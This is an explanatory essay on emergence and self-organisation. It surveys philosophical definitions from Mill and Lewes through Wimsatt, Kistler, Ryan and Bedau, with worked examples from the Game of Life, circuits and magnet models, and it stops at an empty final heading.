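# Emergence and self-organisation: what each means, how they differ, and how kinds of emergence are ranked

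## Parts, wholes and levels of description

Emergence is the appearance, in a system made of parts, of properties that the parts lack. Self-organisation is a process in which a system gains or keeps order without control from outside. Both ideas belong to the science of complex systems and to the philosophy of science, and writers in both fields often use the two words interchangeably, perhaps because one system can show both, as a tornado does. A tornado consists of air, water and dust, and everything it does depends on what they do. Yet a person can understand tornadoes rather well without knowing any particle physics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*. A tornado shows emergence because the funnel has a shape and track of its own, and self-organisation because nobody steers the air into a funnel.

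### Five example systems

A simple example is a gas in a closed box. Its molecules collide with one another and the walls. The gas as a whole has a steady pressure and temperature, although no single molecule has either.

When a thin, level layer of fluid is heated gently from below, it stays still and the heat passes through it. The historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller describes in *Organisms, Machines, and Thunderstorms* (2009) how, at a critical rate of heating, the uniform layer becomes unstable and then settles into a stable hexagonal pattern. Warm fluid rises and cooler fluid sinks in each cell of the pattern.

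The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life, a grid of square cells, each live or dead. Only two rules apply at each step. A live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live.

Ants leave a scent chemical, a pheromone, as they walk, and they tend to walk where the scent is strong. A trail between nest and food can form this way even though no ant has a plan of it. Similarly, traders in a market place orders that together set a price. But a trader who watches the price responds to a number that sums up the whole market, while an ant responds to the scent in front of it.

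### The vocabulary

A system is a set of parts considered together, with a boundary between what belongs to it and what does not. The choice of boundary can determine whether a case counts as self-organisation. *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation* (De Wolf and Holvoet, 2005) gives the example of plugging a new device into a computer. The computer organises itself if it configures the driver, but not if the user has to install the driver. If the system includes the user as well as the computer, however, the user's work is no longer control from outside.

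A part is whatever the chosen description treats as a unit, such as a molecule or an ant. Two parts interact when the state of one affects what the other does next. Ants in separate jars do not interact, even if the jars are side by side, so they do not form a trail.

The micro level describes a system by its individual parts, and the macro level describes it as a whole. For the gas, the micro level lists the position and velocity of every molecule, while the macro level gives pressure, volume and temperature. Whether a description counts as "macro" depends on which other description it is compared with. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2009), in *Emergence and Self-Organization, Take 1*, treats levels as different resolutions of the same system, ranging from a forest through organisms and cells to molecules. The cell that a biochemist treats as a whole is therefore a very small part of what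 a forester studies.

Coarse-graining is a rule that maps many micro states to one macro state and so discards detail. It can be written *M* = *f*(*m*), where *m* is the micro state, *M* is the macro state, and several values of *m* can give the same *M*. A Game of Life board of ten cells by ten has 2¹⁰⁰ possible micro states, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If an observer counts only the live cells, 101 macro states remain, from 0 to 100, and the macro state "50 live" covers about 10²⁹ different boards.

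Other rules are possible for the same board, such as a separate count for each quarter of it, and some are more useful than others. The plain count is a poor one because it does not determine the next count. Three live cells in a row give three at the next step, three in an L shape give four, and three far apart give none. The description of the gas is much more useful. If the gas is thin enough, the equation *pV* = *NkT* links its pressure *p*, volume *V*, temperature *T* and number of molecules *N*, where *k* is a constant of nature, and we can use it without knowing the position of any molecule.

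Supervenience means that no macro property can differ unless something at the micro level differs. Two boxes of gas at different pressures cannot match molecule for molecule. The reverse does not hold, since many arrangements of molecules give the same pressure. Any coarse-graining guarantees supervenience, because if *M* = *f*(*m*), different values of *M* must come from different values of *m*.

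Philosophers usually work with a stricter version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Jaegwon Kim. A family of properties *A* strongly supervenes on a family *B* if, necessarily, whatever has a property *F* from *A* also has some property *G* from *B*, and, necessarily, anything that has *G* has *F*. This means that every macro property a thing has comes with a micro property that guarantees it. "Necessarily" can mean that the guarantee holds in every possible world, or only that it holds given the actual laws of nature. The second, weaker reading leaves room for extra laws that tie the whole to its parts.

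Reduction requires more than supervenience, though the two are easy to confuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* distinguishes two senses of reduction, following the philosopher Tim Crane. Ontological reduction identifies something in one domain with something in a more basic one, as when physicists identify the temperature of a gas with the average kinetic energy of its molecules. In explanatory reduction, a more basic theory explains why another theory is true, as the mechanics of molecules explains why *pV* = *NkT* holds. A property could supervene on the parts without any such explanation being available, and most of the philosophical dispute about emergence concerns such cases.

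An attractor is a state, or a set of states, towards which a system moves from many starting points. In Keller's technical definition, every path that starts in a certain region of the space of possible states, called the basin of attraction, leads to the attractor, and a path that has come close to it stays close after a slight disturbance. In the Game of Life, a square block of four live cells never changes. If any one of the four is missing, the next step restores it, so four different L shapes lead to the same block. An attractor can also be a repeating cycle of states. For example, a row of three live cells alternates between horizontal and vertical forever.

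In the heated fluid, the attractor changes. Below the critical rate of heating, the fluid returns to stillness after a stir, and above it the fluid moves towards the hexagonal cells. In *Emergence as a Construct*, a 1999 article on the history of the idea, Jeffrey Goldstein connects emergence with this appearance of new attractors.

### Mill and Lewes

Aristotle held that a whole is something over and above its parts. The modern discussion starts from a narrower question about causes. In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of the *System of Logic* (1843), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill asked when the combined effect of several causes can be worked out from what each does alone.

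In mechanics this is straightforward. If one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body ends up where it would have been had the forces acted one after the other. Causes that cancel still have their full effect. A stream that fills a reservoir and a drain that empties it may leave the water level where it was, yet each has moved as much water as it would have moved alone. If *E*(*A*) is the effect of cause *A* by itself, the rule is

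*E*(*A* with *B*) = *E*(*A*) + *E*(*B*),

where a difference counts as a sum with a minus sign in it. Mill named this rule the Composition of Causes.

Chemistry breaks it. Mill found no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen in water, and the taste of sugar of lead is not the taste of acetic acid added to the taste of lead. Heat can break the rule with one cause alone: some amount of it makes a body swell, twice as much melts the body, and three times as much decomposes it, and no ratio connects the three results. Mill gave the name "heteropathic" to laws that appear only when causes combine and that are not sums of the separate laws. (Later accounts call laws of the additive kind "homopathic".)

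He thought these cases exceptional, and he thought that even in them some of a body's properties remain additive. The weight of a compound, for example, is still the sum of the weights of its elements. The distinction is therefore between properties, not between things, since the same glass of water has an additive weight and a non-additive power to dissolve salt.

Mill did not distinguish the claim that a joint effect is not the sum of the separate effects from the claim that nobody could deduce it from knowledge of the parts. Later writers have separated the two. Mill was cautious about the second claim in chemistry. Chemists could not yet predict the result of a new combination, but he hoped for general laws connecting the properties of compounds with those of their elements, and he took John Dalton's law of definite proportions as a start. He was firmer about life, writing that no knowledge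 of the substances in a tongue would ever allow us to predict that it can taste.

Wholes very often differ from the sum of their parts, but that alone does not make a property impossible to deduce. In the Game of Life, a live cell on its own dies, so the sum of what three live cells would do separately is an empty board. Three live cells in a row nevertheless persist, and anyone with a pencil can deduce this from the rules.

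The English philosopher and psychologist George Henry Lewes introduced the word "emergent" a generation later, in *Resultants and Emergents*, a passage of his *Problems of Life and Mind* (1875). A resultant is a sum or difference of the forces at work, and an observer can trace it back to them. Lewes's example is a planet's orbit, which results from the planet's forward motion and its motion towards the sun. An emergent arises from causes of unlike kinds, by steps the observer cannot follow. Adding heat to heat gives a measurable result, but adding heat to different substances makes one expand, another melt and a third crystallise.

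The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Lewes's emergents as equivalent to Mill's heteropathic effects. The examples match, but Lewes put more weight on what the observer can trace. He supposed that a mathematical formula might some day express how oxygen and hydrogen become water, and "till then we must regard the water as an emergent." He also argued that every real effect is strictly an emergent, since nobody ever knows all the factors with complete accuracy, and that only idealised cases are exceptions. By that standard, the actual orbit of a planet is emergent too, and the contrast between emergents and other effects reflects the limits of what people can calculate rather than a difference between kinds of thing in nature.

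Scientific progress could therefore undermine claims of emergence. In the 1920s several British writers built a philosophy on the idea, among them C. D. Broad, who held that some properties of wholes could not be deduced from their parts, even in theory. Their favourite examples came from chemistry. From the late 1920s physicists used quantum mechanics to explain how atoms bond, and, as Goldstein recounts, the movement died out during the following decade. He adds that the examples were at fault and not the idea, which is a fair distinction, but the idea then needs better examples.

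### How the two words met

Self-organisation has a separate history. *Self-Organization* (Shalizi, 1997) traces the idea to René Descartes, who in 1637 imagined a chaos of matter that sorts itself into stars and planets under the ordinary laws of nature. Ancient atomists had also explained order without a designer, but they relied on chance and a great deal of time. Immanuel Kant introduced the term, according to the first part of *Organisms, Machines, and Thunderstorms* (Keller, 2008).

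Many histories nonetheless begin with W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. According to Shalizi's *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, Ashby's 1947 paper on the "self-organizing dynamic system" contains the first use of "self-organizing" in print, apart from perhaps a few passing mentions. By "organisation" Ashby meant the rule that determines a system's next state from its present one, but most later writers use the word differently.

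Physicists made the term "self-organisation" popular. In 1967 Ilya Prigogine and Grégoire Nicolis used it, almost in passing according to Keller, for patterns that form in fluids and chemical mixtures while energy flows through them, such as those in a heated fluid layer. Shalizi searched American dissertation abstracts and found the term in four dissertations from before 1970, 17 from the 1970s, 126 from the 1980s and 593 from the 1990s. He considered much of this work fluff.

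Interest in emergence revived over the same years, as computers let researchers follow many interacting parts at once. Researchers used the two terms together in the new "sciences of complexity", above all at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, founded in 1984 by a group of mostly physicists. Researchers there used "emergence" for the large-scale patterns that come from interacting agents, and they looked for self-organisation in everything from fluids to economies. In 1999 Goldstein defined emergence as the arising of new and coherent structures "during the process of self-organization in complex systems". According to Peter Corning's *The Re-emergence of "Emergence"* (2002), John Holland, a computer scientist at the institute, likewise required emergence to come from self-organisation, not central control.

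Definitions like these rule out emergence without self-organisation before anyone has looked for a case. Shalizi objects that each can occur without the other. De Wolf and Holvoet agree, and complain that some authors define emergence when they mean to define self-organisation.

Researchers who used the word "emergence" also did not agree on its meaning. Christen and Franklin, in *The Concept of Emergence in Complexity Science*, found conflicting concepts in the literature, and some authors who defined the word only by example. Examples do little to settle the meaning, because people disagree about even the simplest ones. Corning summarises an online discussion among complexity researchers in the winter of 2000–2001, in which one participant counted temperature and pressure as emergent because they are macro-level averages. Another replied that emergence requires interaction, not just a change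 of scale. Others said that a property is not emergent if someone can calculate it from the parts and their interactions.

All of them could accept that a single molecule has no pressure, but they disagreed about what else a property needs, besides being absent from the parts, to count as emergent. Whether self-organisation is the same thing as emergence is a separate question, and it can't be answered by a definition that already contains both terms.

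## The simplest view: the whole has a property that no part has

On the simplest view of emergence, a property *P* of a system *s* is emergent if *s* has *P* and no part of *s* has *P*:

*P* is emergent in *s* if and only if *P*(*s*) and, for every part *x* of *s*, not *P*(*x*).

A flock of birds can wheel and turn as a group, which no single bird can do. A gas has a pressure, but none of its molecules does. Textbooks often define emergent properties this way, as properties of a whole that none of its parts has, sometimes in stronger words. The systems theorist Peter Checkland wrote in 1981 that emergent properties are "meaningless in the language appropriate to the lower level" (quoted in Ryan 2006, *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*).

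An advantage of this definition is that anyone can apply it by examining the whole and then the parts, without first settling what a complete theory of the parts would contain. It is also neutral about reduction, so a property can count as emergent whether or not it can be deduced from the parts. C. D. Broad's favourite example was silver chloride, whose properties he thought nobody could deduce from those of silver and chlorine. In *The Material Mind* the philosopher Max Kistler points out that those properties were emergent only relative to the chemistry of 1925, because chemists have since deduced a number of them from general laws. On the simplest view their success makes no difference, since an atom of silver still has none of the properties of the salt. As Mario Bunge, who defended a definition of this kind, put it, "explained emergence is still emergence". Most stricter definitions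 keep the simple condition and add to it. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a property that meets the simple condition "nominally" emergent.

In this definition, a "part" has to mean a unit of the micro level, such as a molecule in a gas or a bird in a flock. Half of the gas in a box has the same pressure as the whole, and half of a large flock is still a flock, so if every portion of a system counted as a part, neither pressure nor flocking would be emergent.

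### The charge of triviality

Suppose a wall consists of 200 bricks of 2.5 kg each. The wall weighs exactly 500 kg and no brick does, so on this view weighing 500 kg is an emergent property of the wall. Changing what counts as a part does not avoid this result, because no smaller group of the bricks weighs 500 kg either. The same goes for the wall's exact volume and price. Kistler makes the objection with a person who weighs 70 kg, and concludes that Bunge's definition makes practically every macro property emergent. Emmeche, Køppe and Stjernfelt (1997), in *Explaining Emergence*, likewise note that the broadest reading of "new properties" covers every new property whenever it appears, and that very few scholars want that.

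The wall's mass could be excluded by requiring an emergent property to differ in kind from the properties of the parts, since a brick has mass too and the wall only has more of it. That requires a definition of "kind". If mass is excluded because each brick has a mass, the shape of an arch must also be excluded, because each stone has a shape. Checkland's criterion, that the property be "meaningless" for the parts, would exclude the wall's mass, since "weighs 500 kg" is false of a brick but meaningful. However, it makes emergence depend on vocabulary. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim remarked in 1948 that biology trivially counts as emergent on such an approach, because biologists use terms that physicists and chemists do not have.

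### Wimsatt's four conditions

A more promising test is whether the arrangement of the parts matters. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives four conditions that a property must meet to be aggregative, meaning that the whole has it merely as a sum or collection of what the parts have. Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, first wrote them up as class handouts in 1971. They apply to the composition function, the equation that gives the property of the whole in terms of the properties of the parts:

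1. **Swapping.** The property stays the same when parts change places, or when equivalent parts replace them.
2. **Size.** Adding or removing parts changes the amount of the property at most, and leaves its kind alone.
3. **Reassembly.** The property stays the same when someone takes the system apart and puts it together again.
4. **Interaction.** The parts do not help or hinder one another in any way that affects the property.

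A property that fails any of these conditions is emergent. Wimsatt admits that the conditions are not fully independent. A property may meet them for one way of dividing the system and fail them for another, but it is aggregative only if it meets them for every possible division.

The mass of the wall meets all four. It is still 500 kg if two bricks change places. Adding a brick raises it to 502.5 kg, but the property is still mass. If the wall is knocked down and the bricks are stacked in a heap, their total mass is still 500 kg. The lower bricks carry the upper ones, but this does not change the mass of any brick.

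Volume does not meet all of the conditions. Fifty millilitres of alcohol mixed with fifty of water make only about 96 millilitres, because the two kinds of molecule pack together more closely than each does with its own kind. Wimsatt's example is salt dissolved in water, which takes up less room than the salt and the water did separately. Volume meets the size condition, as more liquid simply gives a larger volume. It meets the reassembly condition if "taking apart" means pouring the mixture into two glasses and back, but not if it means separating the alcohol from the water. Swapping parts within the mixture leaves the volume unchanged, but swapping that turns two separate layers into a mixture reduces it. Volume fails the interaction condition outright, so the volume of the mixture is emergent.

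An electronic oscillator fails much more thoroughly. It needs a coil, a capacitor and a resistor in a closed loop, with a voltage source. No component oscillates by itself. Connected in the loop, the capacitor discharges through the coil, the coil keeps the current going until the capacitor has charged the other way, and the process reverses. When the resistance is small, the frequency is roughly

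*f* = 1 / (2π√(*LC*)),

where *L* is the inductance of the coil and *C* the capacitance. A coil of one millihenry and a capacitor of one microfarad give about 5,000 cycles a second. The components can change places around the loop, but a rearrangement that breaks the loop stops the oscillation, and so does the removal of the capacitor. A random reassembly will rarely work, and the whole effect depends on coil and capacitor acting on each other. Yet an engineer can calculate all of it in advance. Wimsatt uses the case to argue that emergence cannot require a failure of reduction, and it is hard to disagree.

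Other circuits look aggregative only because of simplifying assumptions. Four amplifiers in a row that multiply a signal by 2, 3, 5 and 10 multiply it by 300 in total, whatever their order or grouping. Wimsatt treats this product as aggregative because engineers measure amplification on a logarithmic scale, where the contributions add. But the result holds only while the amplifiers stay in a single row. If some of them run side by side, their positions matter. The result also assumes that each amplifier multiplies every signal by the same factor. Real amplifiers run short of power when the signal is large, so their order matters even in a row. Wimsatt suspects that most apparent aggregativity comes from unnoticed assumptions like these.

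Kistler objects to several of the conditions. A quartz crystal keeps its transparency and shape when molecules change places or a few are missing, though no molecule is transparent or has that shape. This shows that a property can be emergent and still pass the swapping and size tests. The example doesn't refute Wimsatt's view, on which failing one condition is enough for emergence, because the crystal's shape depends on how the molecules bond and so fails the condition on interaction. Kistler also argues that interaction is not sufficient for emergence, because the stones in a heap attract one another by gravity while the mass of the heap remains a plain sum. But Wimsatt's condition concerns only interactions that affect the property in question, and the attraction between the stones does not seem to affect the heap's mass.

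The more serious difficulty is that this view counts almost every property as emergent. Wimsatt finds hardly any aggregative properties besides the quantities that physicists treat as conserved, such as mass-energy, momentum and net charge, and concedes that the result is "a very weak notion of emergence". Wimsatt (1997), *Aggregativity*, defends it on the grounds that most scientists already call a property emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised. That may be so, but it puts the volume of a mixed drink in the same class as the properties of a living cell.

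Even mass is not exactly additive. Atoms lose energy, and therefore mass, when they bind into a solid, so the solid weighs slightly less than its atoms would separately. For a 500 kg wall, the difference is well under a milligram. Kistler accepts that if emergence requires only a departure from simple addition, the mass of a solid is emergent relative to its atoms.

### New powers and new laws

Kistler therefore asks for more. A property is new, in *The Material Mind*, if it has new causal powers that correspond to new laws. A causal power is what a thing can do because it has the property, as haemoglobin can pick up oxygen and release it. (Whether a whole can also act on its own parts, which is called downward causation, is a separate question.) Kistler turns this into two requirements:

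- A non-linear law fixes the property of the whole from the properties of the parts, and nobody could derive this law from the laws that govern the parts in isolation.
- The property differs from the properties of the parts in quality and not only in quantity, by some mathematical standard.

His main example of the first requirement is the simplest molecule there is, the hydrogen molecular ion, which consists of two protons and one electron. Its energy is given by

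*H* = *p*²/2*m* − *e*²/*r*₁ − *e*²/*r*₂ + *e*²/*R*.

The terms stand for the electron's energy of motion, its attraction to each of the two protons at distances *r*₁ and *r*₂, and the repulsion between the protons at distance *R*. Physicists can deduce from this expression that the total energy is lowest at one value of *R*. Pushing the protons closer together or pulling them farther apart takes energy, so the ion holds together. A proton alone has no such distance. The ion's stability is both deducible and emergent, because the expression is not the sum of what holds for each body separately.

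"Non-linear" is a loose word for this, because the expression is a sum. The important feature is that some of its terms involve two particles at a time. Two stones that attract each other by gravity also have an energy term of that kind. Nearly any system of interacting parts will therefore meet the first requirement, so whether something counts as emergent depends mostly on the second.

Kistler shows why the second condition is necessary with the Weber–Fechner law, *S* = *k* log *I*, which relates the strength of a sensation *S* to the intensity of the stimulus *I*, with *k* a constant. The law is not linear, but doubling the intensity of a light only makes the sensation stronger by *k* log 2, and it remains the same kind of sensation. The mass of a solid is also excluded, because it differs from the summed masses of the atoms only in amount.

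Unlike an ideal gas, a gas that can turn into a liquid behaves differently above and below a critical temperature. Above it, the volume always grows as the pressure falls. Below it, there is a stretch where the volume grows at constant pressure as the liquid boils. A small change in the energy of the molecules, if it crosses the critical value, changes the form of the law that connects pressure and volume. For this reason, Kistler counts being liquid or gaseous as emergent. An ideal gas never condenses and has only resultant properties, such as pressure and temperature. The participants in the online discussion who refused to call averages emergent would have accepted this classification.

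The criterion's weak point is its standard for when properties differ qualitatively. Kistler first tries topology, in which two curves or spaces are alike if one can be stretched into the other without cutting or gluing. This is too strict a test of difference, because the pressure curves above and below the critical temperature can be stretched into each other. The final version therefore allows "other mathematical criteria", but doesn't list them. It improves on asking whether two properties are of the same kind, but that question partly remains.

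### Scope instead of level

Alex Ryan's paper, which appeared in the journal *Complexity* in 2007, starts from the complaint that talk of levels is circular. Systems theorists explain emergent properties by levels and then identify the levels by their emergent properties. Ryan uses three other terms:

- **Scope** is the set of components inside the boundary of the system, together with the stretch of time under consideration.
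- **Resolution** is the finest difference between two configurations that a description can register.
- **State** is the information that tells one configuration from another, at a given resolution and moment.

A macrostate has a broader scope than a microstate, a coarser resolution, or both. Gignoux, Chérel and colleagues (2017) observe in *Emergence and complex systems* that all definitions of emergence assume a system that people can describe both macroscopically and microscopically. Ryan's definition does too, but Ryan separates differences in scope from differences in resolution and asks which can produce an emergent property.

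In the first case, only the resolution differs. Anyone with a full Game of Life board can count its live cells to get the coarse description "50 live". In general, if a coarse-graining *C* turns the microstate *μ* into the macrostate *M* = *C*(*μ*), then an observer can detect in *μ* whatever they can detect in *M* by applying *C* first, though the right *C* may be extremely hard to find. Ryan calls such properties "weak" emergent properties, using "weak" in the same sense as the complexity researcher Yaneer Bar-Yam, and regards them as limitations of the observer.

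Suppose instead that only the scope differs and the resolution stays the same. A property is then a "novel" emergent property if a set of components has it but no smaller selection from that set does. The smallest set with the property is its minimal macrostate. This definition also covers the flock, since one can keep removing birds until the rest no longer flock. Ryan gives three examples.

A Möbius strip is a band with a half twist, so that it has only one side. If the strip is a loop of triangles, removing any one of them leaves an ordinary ribbon with two sides. One-sidedness is therefore a property of the whole loop. Ryan adds that the number of triangles makes no difference, but this is true only if the band is one triangle wide. A wider band is still one-sided after a triangle is removed from its middle, and the minimal macrostate is a thinner loop inside the band.

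The second example is a scheme for sharing a secret, due to the cryptographer Adi Shamir. Suppose the secret is 7 and a randomly chosen number is 3. Each person receives the remainder when 7 + 3*x* is divided by 11, so the first person (*x* = 1) gets 10 and the second (*x* = 2) gets 2. Neither person alone learns anything about the secret, because every number from 0 to 10 is equally consistent with a single piece. Together they can recover the 7, so the pair of pieces determines the secret, a property that neither piece has.

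The third example is a pattern that extends over time. If a pattern repeats every *P* steps, an observer must see at least *P* + 1 successive states to see it repeat. The alternating row of three live cells in the Game of Life has a period of two, so an observer must see three successive boards to see it return to its initial state.

Ryan concedes that it is trivial to define an emergent property as one present in the macrostate and absent from the microstate, and relies on the minimal macrostate to give the definition content. But the wall passes that test too, because the 200 bricks weigh 500 kg and no smaller selection of them does. A further rule excludes the wall. Ryan says that sums, averages and other linear operations cannot produce emergent properties because they give the same result for any arrangement of the components. This rule is close to Wimsatt's swapping condition, but it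 is too broad. In the example above, the secret is twice the first piece minus the second (20 − 2 = 18, which leaves 7 after division by 11). That operation is linear, but its result depends on the order of the pieces. Ryan's reason applies only to plain sums and averages, so the rule should probably be limited to them.

Attention to scope also helps identify which system has a property. A key alone opens nothing, so Ryan assigns the power to open a door to the lock and key together, even though people say the key has it. Similarly, the smell of ammonia belongs to the gas and a human nose together.

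### Static shapes and designed machines

None of these definitions depends on how the whole came about or whether it changes. The shape of a quartz crystal is emergent for Wimsatt and for Kistler, even though the crystal is static. Emmeche and colleagues, however, note that a person can construct many patterns, such as ornaments, that are not evident cases of emergence. They suggest that emergence requires patterns which self-organisation keeps stable and reproducible. That would exclude the ornament, but it adds a condition about origins. Two tiles with the same pattern could then differ in whether the pattern is emergent, depending on who or what made them.

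Ryan solves this by separating the property from the process. An emergent property can belong to a system at a single moment, as one-sidedness belongs to a Möbius strip. Emergence is the event in which the assembly, breakdown or restructuring of a system produces a novel emergent property. For the strip, this happened when someone glued the ends together. Making more copies of the strip produces no novel property, so it counts as growth rather than emergence.

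Machines also have emergent properties in this sense. Ryan describes clocks, radios and aeroplanes as designed for specific, predictable emergent properties, and Wimsatt's oscillator is another example. Most machines contain redundant parts, such as the fourth engine of an aeroplane that can fly on three, so the minimal macrostate is smaller than the machine.

Ryan makes one reservation about central control. If a builder follows a template that already has the property, the property emerged in the template, and building only enlarges it. This works well for shapes, since the plan of a star-shaped fort is itself a star, but it rarely applies to what machines do. A circuit diagram does not oscillate, so the oscillation emerges in the circuit, even though an engineer planned every connection.

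## The view that emergent properties can be found only by simulation

Bedau calls a property "weakly emergent" if the only way to derive it is to simulate everything the parts do. An oscillator's frequency does not qualify, because an engineer can calculate it from two numbers without following the current around the loop. Bedau ranks weak emergence between nominal emergence and strong emergence, in which the whole has causal powers that cannot be explained in terms of its parts.

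### Bedau's definition

Take a system whose parts change state by a fixed rule *D*. If *m*₀ is the micro state at the start, *t* applications of the rule give the micro state *D*ᵗ(*m*₀), and a coarse-graining *f* turns this into the macro state

*M*ₜ = *f*(*D*ᵗ(*m*₀)).

Anyone with enough time can find *M*ₜ by applying *D* over and over, which Bedau calls a simulation. Sometimes there is also a shortcut, an argument or formula that leads from *m*₀ and *t* to *M*ₜ without going through the states in between. Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) calls a macro state weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation. The external conditions are the starting state, anything that enters or leaves the system, and the outcomes of any chance events.

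Bedau's emergent properties can be deduced, unlike Broad's, so they are predictable in principle, although "predicting" them means watching the system unfold. For this reason Collier (2013), in *Emergence in Dynamical Systems*, finds Bedau's weak emergence much less interesting than the traditional idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "weak" far more broadly than Bedau does, for any emergence compatible with physicalism, the thesis that physical phenomena wholly constitute and determine everything else in nature.

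Bedau revised the account in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2002). It now also requires the property to be of a kind that the parts cannot have, and it allows weak emergence to come in degrees. In the central case, the property can be derived only by a finite and feasible simulation. In a weaker case, a shortcut exists in principle, but nobody could use it in practice. In a stronger case, the simulation would be unfeasible or never end.

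### A glider and an R pentomino

In the Game of Life, survival takes two or three live neighbours and birth takes exactly three. The glider is a pattern of five live cells. Here are its first four steps, with # for a live cell:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4

. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
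. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At each step two cells die and two become live. In the first step, the top cell and the left end of the bottom row die, since each has only one live neighbour. The dead cell above that left end and the dead cell below the middle of the row become live, since each has three live neighbours. By step 4 the original shape is back, one cell further down and one to the right.

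The rules are the same everywhere on the board, so the next four steps must repeat the first four. After 4*n* steps on an otherwise empty board, the glider is *n* cells down and *n* cells to the right of where it began. After a million steps it has moved 250,000 cells down and 250,000 to the right, which we can work out without simulating them all. Collier lists gliders as an example of weak emergence, but the path of a lone glider doesn't qualify by Bedau's definition, because simulating four steps is enough to predict its position after any number of steps.

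The R pentomino also has five live cells:

```
. # #
# # .
. # .
```

In the Game of Life, the R pentomino grows irregularly, throwing off gliders and scattering debris. The only known way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, and apart from the gliders that have flown away, what remains fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau counts the end of its growth as weakly emergent.

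No algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern in the Game of Life, whether the pattern ever settles down. The proof depends on the fact that patterns can work as a computer. Some patterns, called glider guns, emit gliders at regular intervals, and others destroy any glider that hits them. Streams of gliders can serve as signals, and guns and destroyers together can work as logic gates. Conway proved that such parts can form a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually halts. (If one existed, a programmer could write a program that used the algorithm to predict its own behaviour and then did the opposite.) Because patterns in the Game of Life can run any program, the same limit applies to them.

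This theorem is about all patterns taken together, so a particular pattern may still have a shortcut. Bedau concedes that there is no known proof that the fate of the R pentomino can be derived only by simulation, but holds that such claims can still have good empirical support. That is reasonable, but the support is mostly that nobody has found a shortcut, while the definition requires that none exists.

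Observation can still reveal regularities. Most random Game of Life boards soon produce a glider, and a researcher can measure how often by running many of them. In *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, Schmickl (2022) found that simple macro-level models predict the game well once fitted to simulation data, while a model built up from the micro level fails. A better micro-level model might still succeed.

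Bedau's other main example is a model by the physicist Norman Packard, in which simulated organisms search for food and pass on their search strategies with mutations. When the mutation rate itself could evolve, it fell in run after run to between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred. In one run the researchers scrambled every organism's strategy at step 333,333. The mutation rate rose sharply while the population relearned how to find food, and then fell back. Nothing in the model sets the rate for the population as a whole, and Bedau sees no way to derive this pattern except by running the model.

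### Computational irreducibility

The computer scientist and physicist Stephen Wolfram called the general condition "computational irreducibility". A process is computationally irreducible if no computation can predict its outcome with substantially less work than running the process. Finding its state after a million steps then takes about a million steps of work.

Spreading Life, Bedau's name for a variant of the Game of Life, is reducible, meaning that its later states can be calculated without simulating each step. In it, a dead cell becomes live if at least one neighbour is live, and live cells never die. A single live cell grows into a square with sides of 2*t* + 1 cells after *t* steps. The number of live cells after 1,000 steps is therefore 2,001², or 4,004,001, and the calculation is no harder for a later step. The Game of Life has rules of about the same length, so the complexity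 of the rules does not explain the difference in reducibility.

Bedau treats computational irreducibility and weak emergence as the same thing, but irreducibility describes a whole process, while weak emergence describes one property of it. The Game of Life is irreducible in general, yet the path of a lone glider can be predicted without simulating each step.

Israeli and Goldenfeld point out in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) that the definition is also somewhat loose. It is not always clear how to compare the work done by different kinds of computer, and even an irreducible process may allow some reduction in work. They therefore treat irreducibility as equivalent to undecidability, which means that no algorithm is guaranteed to answer certain questions about the process in a finite time. Undecidability is easier to prove,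 but it concerns the unlimited future, so it does not cover questions such as the state of a Game of Life board after a million steps, which is always decidable, however much work it takes.

### Undecidable properties of magnets

A computer game may seem a poor guide to nature. Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, proved a similar result for the Ising lattice, a standard model of a magnet. It is a grid of "spins", each in state 0 or 1, and its energy is

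*H* = Σ *c*ₓᵧ *s*ₓ*s*ᵧ + Σ *M*ₓ*s*ₓ,

where *s*ₓ is the state of the spin at position *x*, *c*ₓᵧ is the strength of the interaction between neighbours *x* and *y*, and *M*ₓ is the external magnetic field at *x*. The question is what the lattice looks like when its energy is as low as possible.

In their proof, Gu and colleagues use a lattice of spins to encode a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change by a fixed local rule. They design small blocks of spins that have the lowest energy only when the spins on one edge are the correct output for the spins on the opposite edge. They tile an infinite grid with these blocks so that each layer holds the automaton's next state. A magnetic field along the first row sets the starting state. The lowest-energy arrangement of the whole lattice then contains the automaton's entire history, and if the automaton is a universal computer, some questions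 about that history are undecidable.

Next they add large "magnifier" blocks, each of which fills with 1s if the corresponding cell of the automaton is live and with 0s if it is dead. The lattice's magnetisation (the share of spins in state 1) then depends almost entirely on the long-run share of live cells. That share is undecidable, so the magnetisation is too. With other magnifiers, the same argument applies to correlations between distant spins and to the number of lowest-energy arrangements. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap (short version)* (2015) later showed that it is also undecidable whether a quantum material has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next.

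Gu and colleagues conclude that even a "theory of everything" might not allow physicists to derive all macro-level laws. However, the theorem does not apply to finite lattices, because a computer could in principle check the energy of each of the 2ⁿ arrangements of *n* spins. Gu and colleagues reply that physicists need infinite systems to understand real ones, because concepts such as the phase transition apply strictly only in the infinite limit. That is a good reason to care about the theorem, but it doesn't make any property of an actual magnet impossible to derive. The undecidable cases also go beyond Bedau's central case, since no finite simulation would settle them.

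### Simple rules for irreducible automata

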